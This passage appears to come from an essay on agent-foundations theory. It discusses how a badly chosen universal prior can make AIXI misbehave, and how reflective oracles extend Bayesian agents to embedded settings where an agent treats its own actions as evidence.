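A Solomonoff-style prior isn't enough to rule out such beliefs. Leike and Hutter (2015) show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI can misbehave drastically if the universal computer that defines program length is chosen badly. Changing the computer alters the error bounds of Solomonoff's predictor only by a constant, but no such guarantee is known for AIXI, because a bad prior can stop AIXI from ever seeing the evidence that would correct that prior.

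The 2016 work doesn't need the new theory to answer Kalai and Lehrer's problem, which was about predicting other players and didn't require players to predict themselves. But it was incomplete from the start as a theory of embedded agents, because each player was missing from its own hypotheses. The reflective oracle was general enough to fill this gap, which counts in its favour. Wyeth only had to apply it to the joint sequence of actions and percepts, and Meulemans and colleagues extended it to whole universes. The new agents still have unlimited computing power, so they don't meet Demski and Garrabrant's requirement that an agent's models fit inside the world it is modelling.

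The extension does much more to complete the account of belief than the account of action. The agent in sink or swim can be right about everything that happens and still stay on the wrong island. Thompson sampling overcame a similar obstacle for decoupled players in unknown games. Meulemans and colleagues leave it to future research to adapt this method to agents that treat their own actions as evidence.
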